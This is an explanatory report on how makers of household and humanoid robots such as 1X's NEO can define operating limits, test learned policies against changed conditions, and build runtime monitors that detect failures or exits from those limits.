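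AgiBot also expects users to know where the emergency stop is on the remote control and how to operate it. The conditions of use therefore include a trained person with the remote control, which is a reasonable requirement in a laboratory but a demanding one for a grandparent looking after children.

### What 1X tells buyers about NEO

NEO, made by the American company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots that ordinary households could order. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict it to "personal, domestic use" and otherwise cover matters such as deposits, cancellation, resale and liability. Buyers are due to receive separate Terms of Sale at the time of purchase, which could contain more conditions.

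The product page has more numbers. 1X's *NEO* lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a carrying capacity of 55 pounds (25 kg), a lifting capacity of 154 pounds (70 kg) and an arm payload of 18 pounds (8 kg). These figures don't include the distance at which NEO holds the load. Suppose it stands upright and holds 25 kg with the middle of the load 30 cm in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by

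25 × 0.3 / (25 + 30) ≈ 0.14 metres,

or about 14 cm, so the robot has to lean back to avoid tipping over.

NEO's water ratings are more informative. Its hands are submersible but its body is only splash-proof, so the robot should be able to put its hands in a sink but shouldn't climb into the shower to clean it.

1X also lists a HIC below 250. HIC is the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash testing that combines how hard and for how long an impact accelerates the head:

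HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5,

where ā is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between times t₁ and t₂, in seconds. An average of 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives 0.015 × 49^2.5 ≈ 252. The specification list doesn't identify the impact behind the figure, and a nudge from NEO at its walking speed of 1.4 metres a second is very different from a blow from a hand moving at its listed speed of 8 metres a second. The measure also leaves out other injuries. A low HIC is no protection against hot tea, or against 30 kg of robot falling across a small child's chest.

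The listed top running speed of 6.2 metres a second is 22 km/h. Both the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and the 2024 draft exclude robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. So if NEO ran at full speed in a home, it would apparently fall outside the very standard written for robots like it. 1X could solve this by limiting the speed in software, and nobody needs a robot to sprint down the hall. But the limit would then have to be part of the domain rather than left to the robot's ordinary behaviour. (In Fortune (2026), a reporter describes NEO as slow-moving.)

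In its pre-order terms, 1X describes all its specifications and performance data as only a "general illustration" and does not warrant that the product will match them. Buyers therefore shouldn't treat any of these numbers as a promise yet, and the product page can't serve as an operational design domain.

### Tasks, rooms and the person in the headset

NEO's task limits are less settled than its weight limits. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that 1X will block cooking completely at first. The early robots can do only basic tasks by themselves, but accounts differ on what counts as basic. 1X shows NEO putting away dishes autonomously. SlashGear, in *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, says it ships able to do a number of common chores. BGR, in *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, gives opening a door as an example and suggests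 that anything longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much.

The test that these articles cite is a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial of NEO in October 2025, in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout. SMARTmania reports that even under human control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The test provides evidence about the robot's body and remote control, but almost none about what its learned policy can do.

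For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who operates it remotely. The owner has to let the employee in, by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. 1X calls this Expert Mode. NEO isn't unusual in needing this kind of help. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require remote operation by a person. (Remote help as a fallback after a domain exit is a separate matter, which comes later.)

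NEO can do many more tasks in Expert Mode, but its arms and balance stay the same, and there may still be a child in the kitchen. A domain should therefore state which limits change when a person takes over and which don't. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has separate clauses for autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, so a maker could state a domain for each.

Owners can also pilot NEO with a headset from anywhere in the world. Foreseeable misuse includes a teenager at a friend's house driving the robot into a sister's bedroom to frighten her. The maker has to decide whether its limits on speed, cooking and contact still apply when a customer is the pilot.

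Owners set some of the limits on where NEO can go by marking rooms it must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. SMARTmania describes this as a way to protect the family's privacy, and notes that NEO can't clean a bathroom if it isn't allowed in. The same feature could keep NEO away from a steep staircase or a baby's room. But owners would have to know which rooms were unsafe for NEO to enter, and 1X is in a better position to find that out.

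Here are the limits that these makers set for five robots, with a question that each set leaves open.

| Robot | Stated limits | What the user has to do | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | Domestic use; cooking blocked at first; 55 lb carried; body only splash-proof | Mark barred rooms; book and admit the remote expert | May it carry hot coffee past a toddler? |
| AgiBot robot | Flat ground; no steep slopes, large drops, humidity or crowds | Know how to use the emergency stop | How steep is "steep"? |
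| Philips vacuum | Indoors; not near fireplaces, showers or pools | Close outside doors; keep pets and children under eight away | How near is "near"? |
| *Kbs W3* floor robot | 0–45 °C; no stairs, open balconies, liquids or sticky surfaces | Clear away cables and sharp objects | What if the user misses a nail? |
| SoftBank Robotics cleaner | Wheels always in contact with the floor | Put out signs; stop children and pets touching it | How close may a child come? |

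The vacuums have the most specific rules about places, probably because they do only one job. NEO has the most numbers, but they mostly describe the robot rather than the home. AgiBot's instructions list the right sort of conditions but leave the user to judge them. A maker could combine the three approaches by adding figures like NEO's to AgiBot's conditions and writing them as instructions as plain as "keep all doors leading outside closed".

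NEO's limits are also likely to change after the sale. 1X tells early owners to expect basic autonomy at first and new abilities later. If 1X lifts the block on cooking, a family that had prepared its home for a robot that folds laundry would own one that can turn on the hob. 1X would then need to tell the family which hobs and pans it had tested, and who could be in the kitchen while the robot cooks.

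## How well do learned robot policies cope with changed conditions?

A maker who writes "at least 100 lux" into a domain needs some reason to think the robot works at 100 lux. For a learned policy, the training data are not a reliable guide, because the policy can fail even in conditions they cover well. It can also work in conditions that are missing from the data.

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on 40 demonstrations of each of 200 simulated household tasks, then tested them on the same tasks with the same objects and instructions. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in only 31.8% of its attempts.

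When asked to pick up named objects and put them away, a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones. According to *π0.5* (2025), the company's post announcing the model, the robot succeeded 94% of the time with kinds that weren't in its training data and 83% of the time with kinds that were. The robot could therefore handle unfamiliar kinds of object, though the ones in this test may have been easier to grip.

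Training data can also have gaps within the range of conditions they cover. The recordings might include dim kitchens and full mugs but never a full mug in a dim kitchen. Developers can therefore use the training data to decide what to test, but they must base the robot's operating limits on the test results.

### Tidying a stranger's house

Makers who want a broad domain can cite the model π0.5. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, according to the research paper *π0.5* (2025). The data also included recordings from other kinds of robot, captioned images from the web, and sessions in which people talked a robot through a task.

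The study then tested two-armed robots on wheels in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Each task took about two to five minutes. The robots received a general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and chose the steps themselves. Over ten trials of each task, they succeeded fairly consistently in all three homes.

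To test how much the variety of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct training samples each time. They tested each version in mock homes, adding bed-making to the list of tasks. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes. For tasks and rooms like these, the domain can therefore include homes the robot has never seen.

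Success with unfamiliar kinds of object depended heavily on the other training data. It fell from 94% to 31% when the company left out recordings of stationary robots in other homes, and to 74% when the company left out the web data instead.

Three real homes are very few, though. Suppose the company had picked them at random and the robot had passed in all three. If a fraction p of all homes would defeat the robot, the chance of three passes in a row is

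(1 − p)³,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out failure in more than half of all homes. Ruling out failure in more than 5% of homes would take 59 passes in a row.

The scores also measure tidying rather than safety. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores around 50%, and chipping a plate wouldn't necessarily lower the score. The model sends its commands directly to simple motor controllers, with no separate collision detection.

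The failures the paper describes would help anyone writing a domain. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and it could get stuck opening and closing the same drawer. A maker could turn the problems with handles and stiff cabinets into attributes by listing the types of handle the robot can use and the greatest force it can pull with.

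Physical Intelligence has since published π*0.6 (November 2025), which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve success rates and speed on real tasks. In April 2026 it published research on π0.7. Live in the Future reports that this model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, though its training data included only two air-fryer episodes, neither of which involved cooking. This result is a good reason not to treat the training data as the limit of what a policy can do. But it doesn't justify adding air fryers to a robot's operational design domain, because one success gives almost no information about how often the robot would burn the food or damage itself.

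### Moving the camera

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs score above 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven things about these tasks. According to *LoopVLA* (2026), the changes range from low-level ones, such as noise in the camera image, to a different arrangement of objects or a different starting pose for the arm. Here are the average success rates after each change for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a better fine-tuning method.

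| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performs well with a new background but poorly with a new starting pose. That would be a problem in a home, where a robot's arm is likely to start each job wherever it finished the last one. A humanoid's head camera also changes viewpoint whenever the robot leans over.

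The scores behind these averages vary widely between groups of tasks. After a change of viewpoint, OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.3% on the group that tests spatial relations, but only 38.7% on long tasks. With reworded instructions, it scored 99.0% on one group and 53.2% on another. The 99.0% doesn't necessarily show that the policy understood the instructions, because a policy that ignored them and always performed the usual task in each scene would also be unaffected by new wording. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that reported scores above 90% largely reflect memorised responses to the training set rather than an understanding of instructions.

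Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the changed ones, a drop of 10.4 points, compared with 85.7% for π0.5 on the changed tasks. The new policy loses only 2.0 points when the arm starts in a different pose, 4.1 when the background changes and 7.0 when the instructions are reworded. It learned from the standard demonstrations, so memorising them can't fully explain its scores on the changed tasks. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved.

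Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), for example, tests policies on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus with one attempt per task, and takes the published scores it compares them with from other sources. Its own comparisons, with and without the same new training method on two base models, are more useful. On Ovis-U1, the method helped most with camera changes, where 71 tasks succeeded only with it and 9 only without it. On Wan, the camera results were nearly even, with 31 tasks succeeding only with the method and 28 only without it, and the largest gain came with changes to the robot's starting state. A maker therefore can't assume that a robot will keep its strengths after a software update replaces its policy, and has to run the tests again.

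*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) makes comparisons fairer by measuring each policy against its own score on the unchanged tasks, in the same test set-up. A maker needs to know both that original score and how far it drops, because a policy that goes from 20% to 19% is robust but still too poor to be useful.

### Matching the tests to the domain

To turn results like these into limits, a maker has to know which attribute each test varies. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes by whether they affect what the policy sees, what the instruction means, how the robot has to move, or some combination of these. This gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories, excluding the case where nothing changes. This table matches each category to an attribute of the kitchen robot's domain, using invented examples.

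| What changes | Example | Domain attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The lamp over the table is dimmer | Light at the table |
| Instruction | "Clear up" replaces "clear the table" | None |
| Movement | A cup looks the same but is heavier | Mass of item |
| Image and instruction | "Take the blue cup", where a white one used to stand | Item |
| Image and movement | Two bowls stand in front of the plate | Objects to move first |
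| Instruction and movement | "Use the lower rack" replaces "use the upper rack" | Dishwasher |
| All three | "Take the soup bowl", on a table that never had one | Item |

The empty cell is a gap in the domain, which has no entry for how instructions are worded. Rewording alone can make some policies fail, so the maker should add an entry that lists the instructions the robot accepts.

The domain also limits conditions that these tests don't vary. If a cup holds hot tea instead of cold, the camera image may look the same, and the same movement will get the cup to the sink. This change fits none of the seven categories in LIBERO-Plus, but the domain limits the temperature because hot tea could scald a child. Most of these tests also leave out people. None of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus involves anyone approaching the robot, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for the domain's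 limits on how near a child or pet may be.

The taxonomy's seven categories are presented as complete for the policies it covers. The more detailed axes within them were chosen subjectively and are meant as a starting point, so testing a robot on every axis doesn't prove that the tests have covered everything.

### Getting the job done unsafely

In most of these tests, a robot that puts the jar on the shelf has passed, even if it spilled half the contents on the way. Peng and colleagues score safety separately, using rules that software checks at every step of the simulation. One rule forbids lifting a jar before it is closed:

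(not lifted) **W** closed,

where **W** means that the first condition must hold until the second comes true, or for the whole run if it never does.

The trained policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful attempts. Two policies, π0 and π0.5, completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke rules in 23.8% of all its attempts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

Counting violations alone can also mislead, because the safest-looking policies did the least. Before training on these tasks, the policies got through 78–83% of attempts without breaking a rule but completed at most 1.8%. In between half and four-fifths of those safe attempts, the robot never touched anything relevant. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects:

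violation rate = share of attempts in which the robot touches a task object × share of those attempts that break a rule.

After training, π0.5 handled objects 84% of the time, up from 41%, but broke rules in only 21% of those cases, down from 54%. Its overall violation rate therefore fell from about 22% to about 18%. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, also broke rules less often once it was handling something, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3% because it handled things much more often. An update that makes a home robot more capable could likewise cause more accidents in a week, even if each action becomes safer.

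The researchers then repeated every task under the same safety rules but with one thing changed: the colour of the target object, the wording of the instruction, the location of the objects or the surrounding room. Changing the room or the colour reduced π0.5's safe successes more than the other changes did, whereas rewording the instruction eliminated almost all of SmolVLA's. Because the most damaging change depends on the policy, these results don't give makers a general ranking of the attributes by importance.

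A robot's operating limits need to be enforced even if its policy is told what they are. When Peng and colleagues added the safety rule to the instruction in plain English, during both training and testing, the share of π0.5's attempts that stayed safe after it touched something rose from 61.0% to 73.5% on the jar tasks but fell from 69.7% to 61.5% on tasks with stacked objects.

Some tasks are unsafe even when the robot performs them skilfully. A contextual hazard depends on what objects are and how they relate to each other. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for such hazards with pairs of scenes that require similar movements. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a hob in the second. If the robot puts it on the tray but not on the hob, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

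Chen and colleagues trained four policies on safe scenes only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, and the same pattern appeared on a physical arm. The researchers also recorded near-completions of dangerous actions, so a robot that dropped a power bank just short of the hob wasn't credited with avoiding the danger. Adding examples of refusal to the training didn't reliably solve the problem, because the policies relied on superficial cues when safe and unsafe scenes looked or sounded alike.

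An operational design domain that lists permitted objects separately can miss dangerous combinations. Power banks and hobs might each be on the list, even though putting a power bank on a hob is dangerous. A maker who tested only sensible requests would see scores improve with every new version but would not find out how the robot responds to a dangerous request like this.

### Some chores are much harder than others

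A robot policy's success on one task may be a poor guide to its success on another. Gao, Shi and colleagues built 112 simulated tasks for *ManiLadder* (2026) and graded them from Level 1 to Level 4 by how often a small reference policy succeeded after 20 demonstrations. The policy succeeds at least 60% of the time at Level 1 and no more than 4% at Level 4. It unfolded a shirt in 70% of attempts, folded one in 44%, and never built a tent. The team had to revise the tasks about four times on average to bring them to the intended level, which suggests that even specialists are poor at predicting which tasks will be hard for a robot.

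A general-purpose robot may also need a single policy for all its tasks, which can perform much worse than separate policies. When Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of π0.5 for each task, the average success rate was 33.5%. A single copy trained on all 112 tasks averaged 8.6% and did worse on every group of tasks. On Level 1, the average fell from 75.4% to 25.9%. A maker that tests separate policies for dishes and laundry therefore can't claim those results for a robot that runs one policy for both.

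The policies were trained on only twenty demonstrations per task and didn't receive the robot's joint positions, so a company with a large data set could probably do better. But more data alone may not be enough. With ten times as many demonstrations, the average on 16 Level 2 tasks with rigid objects rose only from 21.4% to 31.8%, and on those that needed two arms with grippers it fell from 20.0% to 12.0%.

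Difficulty also depends on the kind of controller. The team had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write control programs for the same tasks. Its programs stacked six blocks every time and completed a Rubik's cube task in 84% of attempts, while neither learned policy exceeded 8% on either task. The programs did badly at some supposedly easier tasks, such as pushing a football. GPT-6 Astra also had joint readings and 20 practice runs per task, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Limiting a domain to "easy tasks" would therefore be useless unless the domain also named the policy and listed the tasks.

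Robots tend to score lower on long tasks, which Gao and colleagues attribute to errors that build up. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Passing a separate test on each skill is therefore weak evidence that a robot can clear a table, which may involve picking up and putting down twenty things.

### What a maker can claim from a test

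Most of these results come from simulators, which predict some things better than others. Gao and colleagues rebuilt eight tasks with a real arm and found success rates close to the simulated ones. Folding a shirt, for example, worked 40% of the time on the real arm and 44% in simulation. Peng and colleagues compared simulation and hardware in twelve matched settings, with 30 attempts in each. The correlation was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the rate of violations. People judged the violations on the real robot, while software judged the simulated ones, which may account for part of the mismatch. A maker can reasonably use a simulator to choose between two policies or to learn what kinds of accident to expect, but shouldn't treat the simulated accident rate as the real one in a safety case.

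Suppose the kitchen robot's maker tests it on hardware. In one test kitchen, at light levels from 100 to 200 lux, the robot carries half-full china cups to the sink 300 times and drops none. If the trials are independent, the maker can say with 95% confidence that this version of the policy drops fewer than about one cup in a hundred under those conditions. The claim doesn't extend to other kitchens, to a light level of 80 lux, to wine glasses or to cups filled almost to the brim. It also doesn't extend to a room with a child in it, unless the trials included a child or a realistic stand-in.

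Even within those limits, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be too high. A family that uses ten cups a day could lose one every ten days.

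## How can a robot tell that it has left its domain?

The kitchen robot's domain requires at least 100 lux at the table. Suppose a bulb fails and the light drops to 90 lux. The policy's training data included plenty of dim kitchens, so the camera images are not unusual, and the robot carries a cup to the sink without spilling. But the robot has left its domain, and its maker never vouched for it at 90 lux. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the robot has left its domain or the policy is failing, should therefore raise an alarm.

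A domain exit, an out-of-distribution input and a task failure are different events, and each can happen without the other two.

| Event | Example in which only this event happens |
|---|---|
| Domain exit | The light falls to 90 lux, but the training data covered dim kitchens and the cup reaches the sink |
| Out-of-distribution input | A fish-shaped plate is unlike any in the training data, but it meets every limit and reaches the dishwasher intact |
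| Task failure | The robot drops an ordinary mug in ordinary conditions |

Failures in familiar conditions are common, as Peng and colleagues' simulations showed.

Task failures and domain exits often coincide, but a monitor built to detect one can be useless for detecting the other. For example, a perfect detector of dropped mugs would give no warning if the robot left its domain because the light fell to 90 lux. Researchers have mostly tested monitors on task failures, so a maker can't assume that a published detection rate also holds for domain exits.

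### Measuring the attributes

The most direct monitor measures each attribute and compares it with its limit in the written domain. A tilt sensor gives the slope of the floor, a force sensor in the wrist gives the weight of a cup, and software that recognises people in camera images gives the distance to the nearest child. Shakeri points out that monitoring needs some protection against measurement error.

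A simple protection is to assume that the sensor error is as large as it can be. If the limit is 1.5 kg and the wrist sensor can be wrong by 0.1 kg, the robot should raise an alarm at any reading above 1.4 kg. A distance limit may also have to account for the object's size. Shakeri asks whether to treat an object as a point or give it an effective radius, and a child whose chest is 1.3 metres away can have a hand only 80 cm away. With a radius of 50 cm and a camera error of up to 10 cm, a robot with a 1-metre limit should raise the alarm when the measured distance to the child's chest is within 1.6 metres.

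A reading can also hover around its limit. If clouds keep moving the light between 98 and 102 lux, a monitor that checks only the limit would stop and restart the robot every few seconds. To prevent this, the maker could require the light to stay above 120 lux for ten seconds before the robot resumes.

Recognising a child is harder than measuring a slope, because the software that does it is usually a learned system that can itself fail. Suppose it processes ten images a second and misses a child in 5% of them. These misses aren't independent, since the software may miss a child under a blanket in every image. The chance of missing a child for a whole second is therefore higher than 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, which is what it would be if the misses were independent.

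Attribute monitors don't depend on the policy, so they keep working after a software update replaces it. Their alarms also include a reason, such as "too dark", that the owner can act on. But they cover only the attributes on the list, and they give no warning that the robot is about to drop a mug when all of those attributes are within limits.

### Signs of trouble inside the policy

Other monitors check what happens inside the policy. Before a learned policy produces a movement, it turns the camera images and the instruction into a long list of numbers called features. One kind of monitor stores the features from successful runs and measures how far the current features are from the stored ones. A large distance means the situation is unfamiliar.

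An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested three such detectors on simulated robots closing a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE* that treating every new situation as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose policies, which will keep meeting new tasks. The fish-shaped plate would needlessly set off this kind of alarm. *VLAConf* (2026) scores closeness to successful demonstrations, then separately computes a calibrated probability that the task will succeed.

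Another kind of monitor checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If the robot plans 16 movements, carries out eight and plans another 16, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan takes the arm to the left of a jug and the new one takes it to the right, the robot may be about to hit the jug.

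Two good plans can also differ by chance, because these policies pick at random among reasonable movements. Agia and colleagues therefore sample a batch of plans each time and compare the whole batches. Their score is the running total

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ,

where each D is the statistical distance between one batch and the next over the moments they share. Adding up the distances means that slight jitter throughout a run can raise the alarm as well as one violent change of mind.

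Sampling plans takes time. Agia and colleagues describe the computation required as negligible, but Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans and found the method too slow for their real robots. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by comparing plans that the policy has already produced, and combines the result with a feature distance.

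A failure predictor instead learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Gu and colleagues train a small network on the policy's features from such runs, and it outputs a score for how likely the current run is to fail. The network adds less than a millisecond per step. However, the maker has to collect failed runs to train it, and has to retrain it when the policy changes because features differ between policies.

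FAIL-Detect, a system by Xu and colleagues, needs only examples of successful runs. In its most reliable version, a network learns to convert the robot's observations into random noise. Typical observations become typical noise, while odd ones tend to produce unusually large values. The score is the sum of the squares of these values. Scoring takes 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, which is fast enough for a robot. However, Xu and colleagues observed that learned scores sometimes depended more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A monitor that used such a score could easily miss a child in the picture.

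### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and the maker has to decide how high it can go before the robot raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using held-out runs, which were not used to train the policy or the monitor. For example, the kitchen robot's maker might accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

1. The maker records 99 successful runs.
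2. For each run, the maker notes the highest score the monitor reached.
3. The maker sorts these 99 peaks from lowest to highest.
4. The 95th peak becomes the threshold, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95. Say it is 7.8.
5. At home, the robot raises an alarm whenever the score goes above 7.8.

If a new successful run happens under the same conditions as the other 99, its peak score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance. This false-alarm rate holds for any score, even a crude one.

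In general, with n runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Since k can't be larger than n, a rate of 5% needs at least 19 successful runs and a rate of 1% needs at least 99. The promised rate is an average over all the sets of runs the maker could have recorded. If the promised rate is 5%, one set of 99 runs could easily give a true rate of 3% or 7%.

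A single threshold for the whole run can be clumsy, because scores naturally rise at difficult moments such as gripping a cup. Gu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time. At each moment t, it is

threshold = μₜ + hₜ,

where μₜ is the average score at that point in the successful runs and hₜ is a margin that the calibration sets. A score of 5 might then raise an alarm while the robot is crossing an empty floor but not while it is closing its gripper. The false-alarm limit still applies to the whole run.

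The calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures. Suppose a monitor's score is one random number drawn at the start of each run. After the five steps above, it would raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, as intended, but it would also detect only 5% of failures. The procedure can't reveal this problem because it uses only successful runs. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of detection would need failed runs too. To guarantee detection of domain exits, the maker would need a representative sample of exits, including kinds nobody had thought of.

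The limit on false alarms also holds only while conditions resemble those of the calibration runs. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on some tasks and applied them to others, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. A manufacturer that calibrates its robots in a test kitchen and sells them to thousands of homes should expect the same problem.

### What the monitors achieved on real robots

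Agia and colleagues combined their plan comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot was making progress. In 2024 they tested the combination, called Sentinel, on ten successful and ten failed runs of a mobile robot that had to push a chair.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
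| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

This is a good result, but the test was small. A monitor that misses about a quarter of failures could still detect ten out of ten. The researchers also calibrated on only ten runs, which is too few for the formula above to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The two parts of Sentinel detect different problems. A policy that confidently does the wrong thing produces plans that agree with each other, so comparing the plans can miss the failure. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the plan comparison alone detected 44% of the failures, while the two parts together detected 93%.

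The alarm times in the table count from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the robot kept going after it began to fail. Measuring that delay requires someone to decide when the failure began. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. Makers need to know the delay because an alarm two seconds after a glass starts to slip is too late.

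FAIL-Detect's hardware tests, in which a two-armed robot had to fold a red towel and clean up a spill, were harder. With the best scoring method for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with about 76% in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing gives 50%. A maker who had to choose one scoring method in advance would probably get less than 74%.

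Xu and colleagues then changed the conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it. In the spill task, they used a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one. With thresholds set from runs in familiar conditions, most of their monitors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a household robot can't collect such runs before it has met those conditions. The researchers add that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

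Whether those alarms were false depends on the domain. If the domain permits only flat or folded cloth, the crumpled towel is outside it, and an alarm in every run is correct. No sensible domain would exclude a green towel, so an alarm in every run would make the robot useless to anyone with green towels. The published false-alarm rates can't separate these cases, because an alarm is counted as false whenever the task succeeds.

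Gu and colleagues tested whether a failure predictor trained on some tasks would work on new ones. On a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate, and excluded three tasks from training. They measured how often a predictor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On the new tasks, no method they tried did better than 64%. In simulation, their best predictor averaged 78%. They suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

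A general-purpose robot constantly gets new tasks, so 64% is the more relevant figure, and it is poor. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on it by adding deliberately altered runs to the monitor's training and calibration data. They put a soft toy or a marker pen near the target, changed the background or reworded the instruction. On a real arm running π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. But a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for constant alarms. The monitor's scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so the best setting would do better.

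The altered runs help only with changes that resemble them, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say they don't restore the formal limit on false alarms. However, a predictor trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. A maker could therefore produce most of the failures in a simulator without damaging anything.

### Using a language model to spot dangerous combinations

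If somebody tells the robot to put a power bank on the hob, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, the policy's plans may be steady, and none of the monitors above is likely to raise an alarm. Recognising a contextual hazard like this takes some knowledge of what power banks and hobs are. A vision-language model can use such knowledge to answer questions about a picture, so it is an obvious candidate.

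Sentinel's results are weak evidence that a model like GPT-4o could tell when a robot has left its domain. Agia and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the robot was making progress on its task. If a robot has been told to put a power bank on a hob, the model could answer yes while the robot creates a hazard. The maker would have to ask about danger instead, and test those answers separately. The results also depended on the input. When the researchers gave the model a single image instead of a video, it reported a failure in every run, including the successful ones.

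GPT-4o was also slow, taking 14.0 seconds on average to reply over the internet. In that time, the kitchen robot can travel 8.4 metres at its top carrying speed of 0.6 metres a second, and a toddler can cross the room and pull a cable. Newer models may reply faster, but the maker would still have to allow for a slow home connection. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o only for problems that can wait, such as a stalled robot. Xu and colleagues mention a faster approach, in which a small classifier uses a language model's internal representations to look for anomalies.

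A slow model could still check a request before the robot moves. Waiting 14 seconds before an unusual job is annoying but harmless, and the power bank would still be on the table. The model couldn't help with hazards that appear halfway through the job.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe movement

An alarm would be more useful if the monitor could also pick a safer movement. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this in simulation. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, pressed with more than 200 newtons, or tilted what it was carrying too far.

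On one set of long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.0% of runs, but only 62.0% of runs were both successful and safe. In the other 26% of runs, the robot finished its task but broke a safety rule along the way, so even a perfect detector of task failures would have missed these violations.

Bolla had the policy propose 16 possible movements at each decision and trained six networks to predict which would be unsafe. The networks were fairly good at detecting dangerous situations, and the best ranked a dangerous case above a safe one 86% of the time. But when some of the 16 movements were safe and others weren't, the networks that could compare them ranked a safe one above an unsafe one only 55–56% of the time, barely better than chance. A network that never saw the proposed movement detected danger as well as any of the others. The networks had apparently learned to recognize risky situations,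 such as a full cup near the edge of a table, but not to tell which movements were safe.

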